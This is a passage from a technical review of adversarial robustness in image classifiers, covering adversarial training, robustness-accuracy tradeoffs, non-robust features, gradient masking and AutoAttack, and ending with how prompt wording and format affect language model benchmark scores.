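| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024, best network | 93.68% | 73.71% | 79% |
| CIFAR-100, best entry on RobustBench | 75.22% | 42.66% | 57% |

The 2017 figures come from projected gradient descent and the later ones from AutoAttack or stronger attacks, so the progress since then is, if anything, larger than it looks. In Schwalbe and Schels's sense, a correct answer from the best of these networks means far more than one from an ordinary network.

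Adversarial training needed large networks from the start. When Madry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attack, some gave every image the same label, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate. Much of the later gain in robustness came from more data, most of it synthetic. Before 2024, researchers had used up to 50 million images made by generative models, compared with the 50,000 real training images in CIFAR-10.

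Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training images D. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss to a formula:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

A, B, α, β and E are fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain if N and D grew without limit. In their version, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. With good images, the fit suggests increasing N and D at about the same rate. The previous record holder was too large for its data. A network with 79 million parameters, less than a third the size, beat it by about one percentage point with the same training computation.

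Their best network used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. The attack made each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, about the level they estimate for people, and that reaching human performance would take roughly 10^30 operations. They estimate that 25,000 H100 processors would need about 3,000 years to do this. The exact figure is unreliable because it extrapolates to a billion times the computation they used, but it does suggest that scaling up the same method won't close the gap. Part of the gap should remain anyway, because some of the attacked images no longer fit their labels.

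In April 2026, RobustBench still listed this network first for CIFAR-10. The second entry is the same network with an added operation, MeanSparse, that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, which would have been a record, but a further attack designed to get a useful gradient through the added operation reduced it to 73.10%. Any accuracy measured under attack could be lowered by a stronger attack, even on a leaderboard with a standard test.

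Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (September 2026) claim a still higher figure in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 76.63% on CIFAR-10, for a network that never trained on adversarial examples. Its neurons behave like coupled oscillators that pull each other towards a consistent state, and it first learned to predict one altered view of an image from another. Without this first stage, the figure was 64.98%. Because the network starts from random internal states, the researchers used a version of AutoAttack for randomised networks and warn against comparing the result directly with those on RobustBench. They also checked for gradient masking with attacks that need no gradients. Later attacks have broken other randomised defences, so this result needs independent testing. The network's clean accuracy is also lower than that of large adversarially trained networks.

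### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Madry and colleagues' network lost 7.9 percentage points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary training. If inputs in use are like the test images, adversarial training therefore produced a worse system, with more than twice as many errors. Suppose instead that an attacker alters a share s of the inputs and succeeds as often as the attacks in the table:

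- ordinary training: error rate = 4.8% × (1 − s) + 96.5% × s
- adversarial training: error rate = 12.7% × (1 − s) + 54.2% × s

The two are equal at s = 16%, so the robust network makes fewer errors only if more than about one input in six is under attack. The best network of 2024 would make fewer errors than even a hypothetical network with perfect clean accuracy and no robustness once s exceeded about 8%. An engineer may still prefer a robust network below these shares if the errors an attacker would choose are especially dangerous.

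Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed data on which the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Suppose, for example, that each input has one strong feature, which has the same sign as the class 95% of the time, and 3,072 weak features, each a random number with standard deviation 1 whose mean leans towards the class by only 0.054. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all the weak features has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.108 can reverse the lean of all the weak features at once, so their average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is too large to flip, so a classifier that uses it alone has 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

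No classifier can have both advantages. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of the inputs, so a classifier must follow the weak features on at least four fifths of these to reach 99% clean accuracy. But the attack makes an ordinary input look just like one of these inputs, so the classifier will follow the weak features there too and get the answer wrong. Its robust accuracy can't exceed 19%.

The conflict arises because a small change makes the evidence for one class look like the evidence for the other. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that photographs are different, and that a network both accurate and robust on the standard datasets exists but current training doesn't find it. Results since 2017 support this, because clean and robust accuracy have risen together. But the best robust network, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%, is still less accurate than good ordinary ones.

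Some researchers try to recover accuracy by limiting the attack during training. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* leaves unaltered the pixels that a person or another network marks as important for the label. The idea is that ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fragile but useful patterns, some of them in the object itself, such as a bird's markings. The paper reports higher clean accuracy with robustness largely intact, and the greatest benefit against small-radius attacks.

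### Robust on the training images, fragile on the test images

Robustness also takes more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for simple models in which each class is a cloud of points around a centre. Suppose the centre of one class is a pattern of 3,072 values, each +1 or −1, and the centre of the other is the same pattern with every sign flipped. Each value in an input varies around the matching value in its class's centre with a standard deviation of 3.7. The classifier isn't given the pattern, so it averages its training examples and checks whether a new input agrees with the average.

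| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 2% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A single training example is a very poor copy of the pattern, but when the classifier processes an ordinary input, the example's errors across 3,072 values mostly cancel. An attacker can change each input value in whichever direction does the most harm, so the errors add up. In the theorem, one example can be enough for accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values.

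Adversarial training on too little data makes a network robust on its training images but much less robust on other images. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that robust accuracy on the test images peaked and then declined during adversarial training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. Ordinary training differs in that continuing for longer than necessary usually does little harm to test accuracy. Stopping adversarial training near the peak improved robust test accuracy about as much as most of the refined training methods published up to then.

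An engineer therefore can't infer from a low adversarial training loss that the network's answer will stay the same under small changes to a new input. For ordinary MNIST networks, Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the critical radii of training and test digits. But adversarial training, unlike ordinary training, is designed to enlarge the radii at the training images, so radii measured there are likely to be larger than those at other inputs.

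The remedy is to measure robust accuracy on held-out images, because Hoeffding's inequality then applies to it as it does to clean accuracy. This guarantee no longer holds if developers use the test images to decide when to stop training. Goodfellow and colleagues instead used a separate validation set, which they attacked in the same way as the training images.

### Changes that the training did not include

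Robustness at the training radius carries over to smaller radii, but not necessarily to larger ones. Madry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, and its accuracy under attack dropped sharply at radii just above that.

Robustness to small L-infinity changes guarantees little under other metrics. Every image within a Euclidean distance of 8/255 also lies within an L-infinity distance of 8/255, so robustness carries over to a Euclidean radius of about 0.03, which is tiny for an image. Madry and colleagues found that their MNIST network also withstood fairly large Euclidean changes. However, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, attacked the same network with a wider range of methods and found it highly vulnerable to such changes. When they measured changes by the number of pixels altered, it was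 even less robust than a network with ordinary training.

The evidence is mostly discouraging for changes that nobody chose deliberately. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ImageNet models on artificial changes and on new collections of real photographs. Robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often carried over little or not at all to the new photographs. Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the main thing that helped, though unevenly.

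RobustBench has a separate ranking for corruptions such as blur and fog, which lie between pixel attacks and new photographs. Its leading CIFAR-10 entries don't rely on ordinary adversarial training. The top two both have 92.78% accuracy on corrupted images. One is a group of networks from which the developers removed 95% of the weights, and the other combines data augmentation with added noise. The next entry, at 92.17%, does train on adversarially chosen images, but it searches for them among the outputs of image-processing networks instead of among pixel changes below a set size. Training on adversarially chosen images can therefore help with natural changes if the search covers changes that resemble them.

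These results limit what engineers can conclude from testing an adversarially trained network. For inputs like the test images, correct answers support the same conclusions as before, because the random-sampling argument never depended on robustness. For inputs altered by up to the training radius, engineers can conclude much more than before, provided that someone measured robust accuracy on held-out images. For fog, a new camera or another country, they need tests under those conditions, just as they would for an ordinary network.

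Even for input changes within the radius, the best CIFAR-10 network's error rate in use could exceed its measured robust error of 26.29%, because adversarial training alone doesn't provide certificates.

### Regularisation, certified training and uncertainty

Schwalbe and Schels's survey also names regularisation, certified training and uncertainty estimates. Regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss, for example on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Within an L-infinity ball of small radius ε, the loss can rise by at most about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so penalising that sum has nearly the same effect as training on a one-step attack. It also has the same weakness, because it controls only the slope at the training image and not the loss further out. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) reports that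 a Euclidean version of the penalty lowered the clean error of an MNIST network from 0.94% to 0.78%. This shows that the penalty needn't harm accuracy, but clean error doesn't measure robustness.

Penalising the weights is cruder than adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.0025 on a network's first-layer weights was already too strong and left the network with over 5% error on its training set. Adversarial training with a radius of 0.25 worked well on the same kind of network. The difference is that the adversarial loss almost disappears once the worst-case score is comfortably high, while a weight penalty continues however high that score gets.

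Certified training replaces the attack with a calculated bound. In the two-neuron example of interval arithmetic, the correct class always led by at least 0.2, but the interval bound put the lowest lead at −0.5. Certified training would adjust the weights until even this loose bound was positive. The resulting network is easy to verify, so its test results can include the certificates that the error limit requires. However, certified training usually lowers clean accuracy more than adversarial training does, because it rules out many networks that are robust but hard to verify. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy is still well below the accuracy that adversarially trained networks keep under attack.

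Uncertainty estimates are meant to flag wrong answers, not correct them, so that a system can slow down or ask a person. This works only if the network's confidence is low when it is wrong. After adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network made far fewer mistakes under attack, but its average confidence in its remaining wrong answers was still 81.4%.

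## Does removing non-robust features from the training data work?

Removing non-robust features from the training data makes a network robust to some very small changes, but leaves almost no robustness at the usual perturbation size of 8/255. The method also requires a network that is already robust. Unlike adversarial training, which changes how a network learns, it changes the data so that ordinary training should be enough. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), and their experiments also show why clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness.

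### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. For two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1:

- f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, so that f correlates with the label.
- f is robustly useful if this average stays above zero after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to every input.
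- f is a useful, non-robust feature if it is useful but the attacker can push the average below zero.

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs using two independent measurements, the shape of the ears and a faint pattern in the fur. Each measurement follows a bell curve within each class. An attacker can change the measurements by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.2.

| | Ear shape | Fur pattern |
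|---|---|---|
| Mean for cats and for dogs | 1 and −1 | 0.1 and −0.1 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 1 | 0.05 |
| Usefulness | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness after the worst change | 0.57 | −0.89 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that uses only this feature | 84% | 98% |

The most accurate classifier uses both ear shape and fur pattern and is right 98.7% of the time, but it gives fur pattern 40 times as much weight per unit. An attack that changes almost only the fur pattern cuts its accuracy to 9%. A classifier that uses only ear shape still has 79% accuracy under attack. Ordinary training rewards correct answers whichever feature produces them, so it favours the classifier that relies on the fur pattern.

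Ilyas and colleagues analysed data of this kind, with one bell-shaped cloud of points for each class. They attribute the vulnerability to a mismatch between the attacker's metric and the natural scale of the data. A change of 0.2 is small in Euclidean distance but equals four standard deviations of the fur pattern. In their analysis, adversarial training makes the classifier treat fragile measurements as noisier than they are and so give them less weight. Whether a feature is robust also depends on how large a change the attacker can make. If the attacker could change the measurements by only 0.05, the fur pattern would count as robust.

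### Building the cleaned dataset

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. They trained it on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. Its last layer before the output turns an image x into a list of numbers, g(x), from which the network computes its scores. They then replaced each training image x, with label y, as follows:

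1. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class.
2. Compute the distance between g of this image and g(x).
3. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces this distance, keeping all values between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat the last two steps until there have been 1,000 changes.
5. Save the result with the label y.

If x shows a ship and the starting image shows a frog, the result contains the ship features that the robust network uses, but the features it doesn't use still come from the frog image. Because the starting images are chosen at random, these unused features are uncorrelated with the labels across the dataset. The argument assumes that the pixel changes don't affect the unused features.

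Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they built another dataset using an ordinary network as the filter. The table gives accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test set, and the radii are Euclidean.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, radius 0.25 | Under attack, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original data | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
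| Adversarial, original data | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, data filtered through the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, data filtered through an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Training on the cleaned data raised accuracy at a radius of 0.25 from 4.49% to 48.20%. But the new network was much less robust than the network used to filter the data, and its clean accuracy was almost ten percentage points lower than with ordinary training. The radii are also small. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over the image moves each colour value by only 2.3 brightness levels.

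Starting from random noise instead of another photograph gave similar clean accuracy, and robust accuracy of 29.40% at a radius of 0.5. The results also held when the new network had a different architecture from the filter, so the images did not simply encode the filter's weights.

The two networks trained on filtered data differ by about two percentage points in clean accuracy, and the more accurate one has almost no robustness. A tester who looked only at clean accuracy would choose the wrong network for any use in which images may be altered.

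### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The converse experiment removes the useful robust features and keeps the non-robust ones. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class, altered the image by at most 0.5 in Euclidean distance so that an ordinary network would put it in that class, and labelled it as that class. For example, a picture that plainly shows a dog might be labelled as a cat.

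The targets were either random or fixed. With random targets, the visible object gives almost no information about the label. With fixed targets, each image gets the label of the class after its own on the list, so the visible object predicts the training label, but a model that relies on it will be wrong on normal photographs. The table gives accuracy on the unmodified test sets after ordinary training.

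| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network that had learned the visible objects from the fixed-target data would have given nearly every test photograph the label of the next class and scored close to zero. The 43.7% must therefore come from the tiny changes. An attack that makes a network label a dog as a cat adds patterns too faint for people to notice, which also occur in ordinary photographs of cats. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

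These shared patterns would also explain why separately trained networks misclassify many of the same altered images, as Szegedy and colleagues found. To test this explanation, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images. When an architecture did better on normal photographs after this training, adversarial examples made for the original network also fooled an ordinary network of that architecture more often.

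A tester therefore can't tell from a correct answer which features the network used. It may have recognised the cat or only the faint pattern. The estimated error rate still holds for inputs from the same source as the test images, but not when something changes the pattern. An attacker can change it deliberately, and a new camera or heavier image compression might change it by accident, though these experiments didn't test either of those.

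Schwalbe and Schels list test set performance and use of the correct concepts as separate goals in their safety template. The wrong-label experiment strongly supports keeping them separate, because a network can score well above chance without learning the concepts a person would use.

### What happens under stronger attacks

Ilyas and colleagues attacked the network trained on cleaned data with up to 2,500 steps of projected gradient descent and with another attack. At a radius of 0.25, its accuracy levelled off at about 48%. But both attacks rely on gradients, so more steps can't rule out gradient masking.

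*Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (Tsilivis, Su and Kempe, 2022) therefore reports a repeat of the test with AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradients. They filtered the data with a network adversarially trained against L-infinity perturbations, and tested with perturbations of up to 8/255. For comparison, the last column shows results for adversarial training on the original images.

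| Network | Cleaned data, clean accuracy | Cleaned data, projected gradient descent | Cleaned data, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 59.15% | 52.91% | 0.00% | 26.18% |
| AlexNet | 51.62% | 25.64% | 0.02% | 18.95% |
| VGG11 | 61.59% | 34.64% | 0.40% | 24.09% |
| ResNet20 | 66.29% | 7.35% | 0.00% | 35.35% |

The small network looked highly robust under projected gradient descent, which left nearly nine tenths of its correct answers unchanged, but AutoAttack changed all of them. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the difference to overconfidence. During training, the network became extremely confident on nearly all test images. The loss and its gradient shrank towards zero on images it classified correctly, so projected gradient descent had no usable gradient to follow there, while both kept growing on images it misclassified.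 Adversarial training instead lowered the loss on all images together and left the network less confident than its accuracy justified.

Earlier cases of gradient masking mostly involved an added component, such as a rounding step or random noise. Here the network was standard and only its training images had changed, so an engineer would have had no obvious reason to suspect masking.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, point out that Tsilivis and colleagues trained without data augmentation. Networks are usually trained with augmentation, which shows them randomly altered copies of their training images. Ilyas and colleagues had used it for their cleaned CIFAR-10 data. Li and colleagues measured the effect of augmentation on networks trained on a cleaned dataset and tested with AutoAttack.

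| Random alterations during training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, Euclidean radius 0.5 | Under attack, L-infinity radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Mirror images | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Shifted crops | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Mirror images and crops | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Mirror images, crops and colour changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

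Augmentation more than doubled robust accuracy at both radii. With mirror images and crops, robust accuracy at the Euclidean radius was 19.49%, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues measured at the same radius with weaker attacks. The networks and training settings differ, but the similar results suggest that gradient masking did not produce most of the original result.

Even so, the robustness disappears as the radius grows. Crawford and colleagues trained a network on cleaned data and measured 42.2% accuracy under attack at 3/255, 9.3% at 5/255 and 2.0% at 8/255. An adversarially trained network still had 61.6% at 8/255. Their attack aimed at one chosen wrong class per image, so an attack aimed at any wrong class would probably lower both networks' accuracy. The gap between the two networks is far too large for augmentation or the choice of attack to explain.

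### Are adversarial examples features or bugs?

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to patterns in the data. If they are right, training on data without those patterns should prevent adversarial examples. But it may not prevent any that come from faults in a particular trained network.

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduced a series of comments on this question in the online journal Distill. In one of them, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that do not rely on properties of the data. His attack changes an image so that one network gives the wrong answer, while a group of separately trained networks still gives the right one. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the wrong-label experiment with such images, the new networks scored 11.3%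 with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, about what guessing would give, so they had learned nothing about real photographs from these changes.

Another objection was that the random-target data might contain some robust features. An attack towards "cat" could add faint traces that people would recognise as a cat. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) estimated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. But leakage can't explain the fixed-target result, because the visible objects in that data would teach a network the wrong classes. A network that relied on robust features would therefore do worse on normal photographs.

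The definitions also count some features as non-robust when their useful part is robust. Suppose we add a random number, which an attacker can easily change, to the robust ear-shape measurement. The sum still correlates with the label, and the attacker can reverse the correlation, so the sum counts as a useful, non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues credit this kind of example to Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). They answer that if real adversarial examples worked this way, the attack would change only the useless part, and networks trained on the wrong-label images could not have classified normal photographs. They accept that their experiments support a stronger claim than their definitions express.

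In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team said that the comments had refined their understanding. They now state in their paper that non-robust features need not be the only cause of adversarial examples, and cite Nakkiran's adversarial examples as a counterexample. They maintain that networks will remain vulnerable unless training discourages the use of such features. This claim is weaker than their paper's title suggests, but the evidence supports it much better.

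Li and colleagues questioned whether non-robust features are really features. They trained networks on the filtered images using three methods that don't need labels: contrastive learning, which teaches a network to represent two altered copies of an image alike; masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in hidden parts; and diffusion, which teaches it to remove added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these three methods and ordinary training with labels was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones.

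The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. Training on images built from the non-robust features of a contrastive network, which learns without labels, gave 60.0% accuracy with contrastive learning but only 18.7% with labels. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods.

This is good evidence that the patterns capture little of what makes a cat a cat. It doesn't weaken the conclusion about testing, because a classifier trained with labels does use these patterns, and they raise its test score whether or not we call them real.

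### Telling the two kinds apart

Both kinds of adversarial example exist, and Crawford and colleagues estimate how common each is by checking whether an attack on one network also affects four others, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. They measure how far the attack moves the average output of these four and divide by the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the attack affected the other networks as much as a real change of class would. A value near 0 means it exploited a fault in the attacked network alone, which they call an adversarial bug.

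The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with a value below 0.10.

| L-infinity radius | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Ordinary training on cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – | 40.3% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% | 30.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% | 9.6% |

For an ordinary network, bugs therefore account for most successful attacks at 1/255 and almost none at 8/255. These figures describe only the examples that projected gradient descent finds, and Nakkiran's method shows that an attacker who looks for bugs can still find them. The measure also assumes that whatever separately trained networks have in common comes from the data, but their shared architecture could also give them common faults. Crawford and colleagues accept that the assumption may fail where results vary a lot between training runs.

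Bugs, which are adversarial images made to fool only one network, respond differently to random changes than ordinary adversarial examples do. When Crawford and colleagues randomly mirrored, cropped, rotated or recoloured the images, about 86% of the bugs returned to their correct label, while ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong target label about 95% of the time.

The two kinds also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that keeps the loss low even when the weights change slightly. It reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average L-infinity change needed to alter the features stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

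The distinction matters for safety designs that compare the outputs of several networks, such as the one Peleska and colleagues proposed for trains. If an attack exploits a bug in one network, the others still give the right output, so the comparison should reveal it. But an attack on non-robust features that the networks share can mislead all of them at once, and the comparison may then miss it.

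### Why the cleaned data lose their robustness

At 8/255, more than 90% of the successful attacks on the new network also had a clear effect on the other networks trained on cleaned data. If cleaning had removed the non-robust features and left only bugs, most of these attacks should have had values near 0. Crawford and colleagues conclude that non-robust features had returned. They then used the new network as the filter for another round of cleaning. The resulting images looked much like the random pictures they started from, as happens when the filter is an ordinary network.

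Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, had already suggested how this can happen. They distinguish non-robust features that are accidents of the dataset from those that are small parts of a robust feature, such as a cat's whiskers. If whiskers alone predict "cat", a network can rely on them and ignore the rest of the animal, so an attacker needs to change only the whiskers. A cleaned image of a whole cat still includes the whiskers, so a network trained on such images in the ordinary way can again learn to rely on them.

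To test for this overlap, Springer and colleagues trained networks on the wrong-label images, where only non-robust features should help, and tested them on images filtered through robust networks, where only robust features should help. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy should be no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, accuracy was 21% to 23% with random targets and 11% to 14% with fixed targets, which control for Goh's leakage. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11%, the fixed-target networks scored 22% to 24%. The CIFAR-10 effect is small once leakage is controlled for, but all these results point to some overlap.

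The overlap makes removing non-robust features difficult even in principle. Developers can choose which images a network trains on, but with ordinary training they can't choose which parts of those images it uses.

### Robustness from data alone

The cleaning method passes on robustness that adversarial training has already produced, but loses much of it. Developers who have the robust network could get better results by using it directly. A cleaned dataset might still save work if they wanted to train many other networks, but they would have to measure the robustness of each one, because measurements made on the original robust network don't apply to the new ones.

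Deoli, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks*, applied the method to networks that divide off-road scenes into regions such as paths and trees. They had 1,442 images and first adversarially trained four networks, one for each combination of two architectures and two metrics. Their evaluation relied on projected gradient descent, so it can't rule out the gradient masking that Tsilivis and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

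Tsilivis and colleagues also tried to avoid the need for a robust network. They used kernel regression, a method that predicts a label from an input's similarity to each training example. Its predictions follow from a formula, so one can calculate how changing a training image would change the predictions under attack. Their program repeatedly attacked the kernel model and adjusted the training images and labels to reduce the resulting errors.

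A small convolutional network trained on the resulting CIFAR-10 images had 72.1% clean accuracy. At 8/255, its accuracy was 67.0% under projected gradient descent but 0.0% under AutoAttack. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, accuracy fell from about 97% under projected gradient descent to 0.0% under AutoAttack, while an adversarially trained network of the same kind kept 88.8%. Training on the adjusted images had made the gradients useless to projected gradient descent without making the network robust.

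Successfully removing non-robust features might also make the training data less private. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, studied attacks that reconstruct people's faces from a face-recognition network. They reversed adversarial training to push a network towards non-robust features. A separate network then matched 6.5% of the reconstructions to the right person, down from 84%, but the face-recognition network became easier to fool with adversarial examples. They suggest that robust features contain the visible detail that makes reconstruction possible. So far the evidence covers only face recognition, but developers who train on private photographs would need to check for this privacy risk before making a network more robust.

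## Are test results for language models weakened in the same way?

Sensitivity to small changes also weakens test results for language models, which take a text, the prompt, and generate another text in reply. Developers usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. One reason the results are weakened, which rarely applies to photographs, is that every question is usually put into the same written instruction. If the model's accuracy depends on how that instruction is worded, the choice of wording affects the whole score, and adding more questions doesn't average out the effect.

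### When are two prompts close together?

An image can change by arbitrarily small amounts, but the smallest change to a text is one character. The ball around a prompt therefore contains a finite number of texts. For a question of 200 letters, counting only replacements of one letter by another:

- texts with one replacement: 200 × 25 = 5,000
- texts with two: 19,900 × 625 = about 12 million
- texts with three: 1,313,400 × 15,625 = about 21 billion

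If a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, a tester could run it on all 5,000 texts with one replacement and know for certain whether its answer ever changes. With three replacements, there are already too many texts to test them all.

The number of edits also doesn't reliably show whether the right answer stays the same. Changing "12 apples" to "72 apples" takes one edit and changes the answer to a sum, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and leave the answer the same. Most researchers therefore define closeness by format or by meaning. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) treats prompts as equivalent if they differ only in format. Its program can change the capitalization of a label such as "Passage", the punctuation after it, the spacing between parts or the numbering of the answer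 options, but it keeps the words.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) also allows typos and paraphrases, as long as the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to answer it. The same condition applies to images, where the true label must not change within the ball. A language model checked samples of the altered questions, and three experts checked the kinds of change most likely to affect meaning. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the question kept all the crucial information.

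### Telling sensitivity from chance

Language models usually pick each word at random, using probabilities that the network computes. The same prompt can get a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next, so comparing single answers doesn't test robustness. A workable definition compares probabilities instead. Write p(x) for the probability that the model answers prompt x correctly, and W(x) for the set of prompts that count as equivalent to x. Then:

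the model is robust at x with tolerance δ if |p(x′) − p(x)| ≤ δ for every x′ in W(x).

The set W(x) replaces the ball. It can contain all texts within a certain number of edits of x, all formats that a program can produce, or all paraphrases. Many testers make the model always choose the most probable next word. Then p(x) is either 0 or 1, so for any δ below 1 the model must be right on all the equivalent prompts or wrong on all of them.

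Suppose a model has a 0.8 probability of answering a question correctly under each of two wordings, so the wording has no effect. If the model answers each version once, it will still be right on one and wrong on the other in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases. At this accuracy, estimating the probability for a single prompt to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 runs.

Romanou and colleagues' measure of sensitivity to wording also includes chance variation. Their models answer every question once in each altered form, and each answer counts as 1 or 0. They divide the variance of these results into variance between questions, because some are consistently easier than others, and variance between answers to the same question. The brittleness score is the second part's share of the total. A model with an 80% chance of answering correctly on every question in every wording would have a brittleness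 score of 100%, even though the wording has no effect on it. Romanou and colleagues accept this and treat the score as an upper limit on the effect of wording. They report scores of about one half for most open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and more than a quarter for two commercial models.

### Early results on formats and instructions

Sclar and colleagues tested several Llama 2 and Falcon models and GPT-3.5 on 53 tasks, using different prompt formats. They measured the spread between the accuracy in the best format and the accuracy in the worst. Over ten random formats, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and it reached 76 points for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. For GPT-3.5, over 320 formats, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. Larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and extra training in following instructions did not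 eliminate the spread.

The choice of format could also change which model scored higher. When either the 13-billion-parameter or the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points in a different format. Sclar and colleagues conclude that comparing models in one fixed format is questionable, because a format that suits one model may not suit another.

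In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) kept the questions the same and reworded the instruction. They ran 20 models on 39 tasks, with about 200 hand-checked wordings for most tasks. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28% on average and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46%. For 15 of 25 tasks, they found two wordings that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. This is a harsh test, because they looked for the most extreme of the more than 15,000 pairs that 175 wordings form. Their measure of agreement across all wordings, which equals 1 when every wording gives the same ranking, is fairer. It was 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and 0.63 to 0.87 on fifteen harder ones.

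### Changed names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 school mathematics problems from a benchmark called GSM8K, replaced the names and numbers with blanks, and filled these in to make 50 new versions of each problem. The steps of the solution are the same in every version, so a model should be about as likely to get each one right, even though the right answer usually changes with the numbers.

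Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on 50 sets of 100 questions. Gemma2-9B's scores on its best and worst sets differed by over 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by around 15. Most models also did worse on the new versions than on the originals, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. The researchers concluded that the models probably match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

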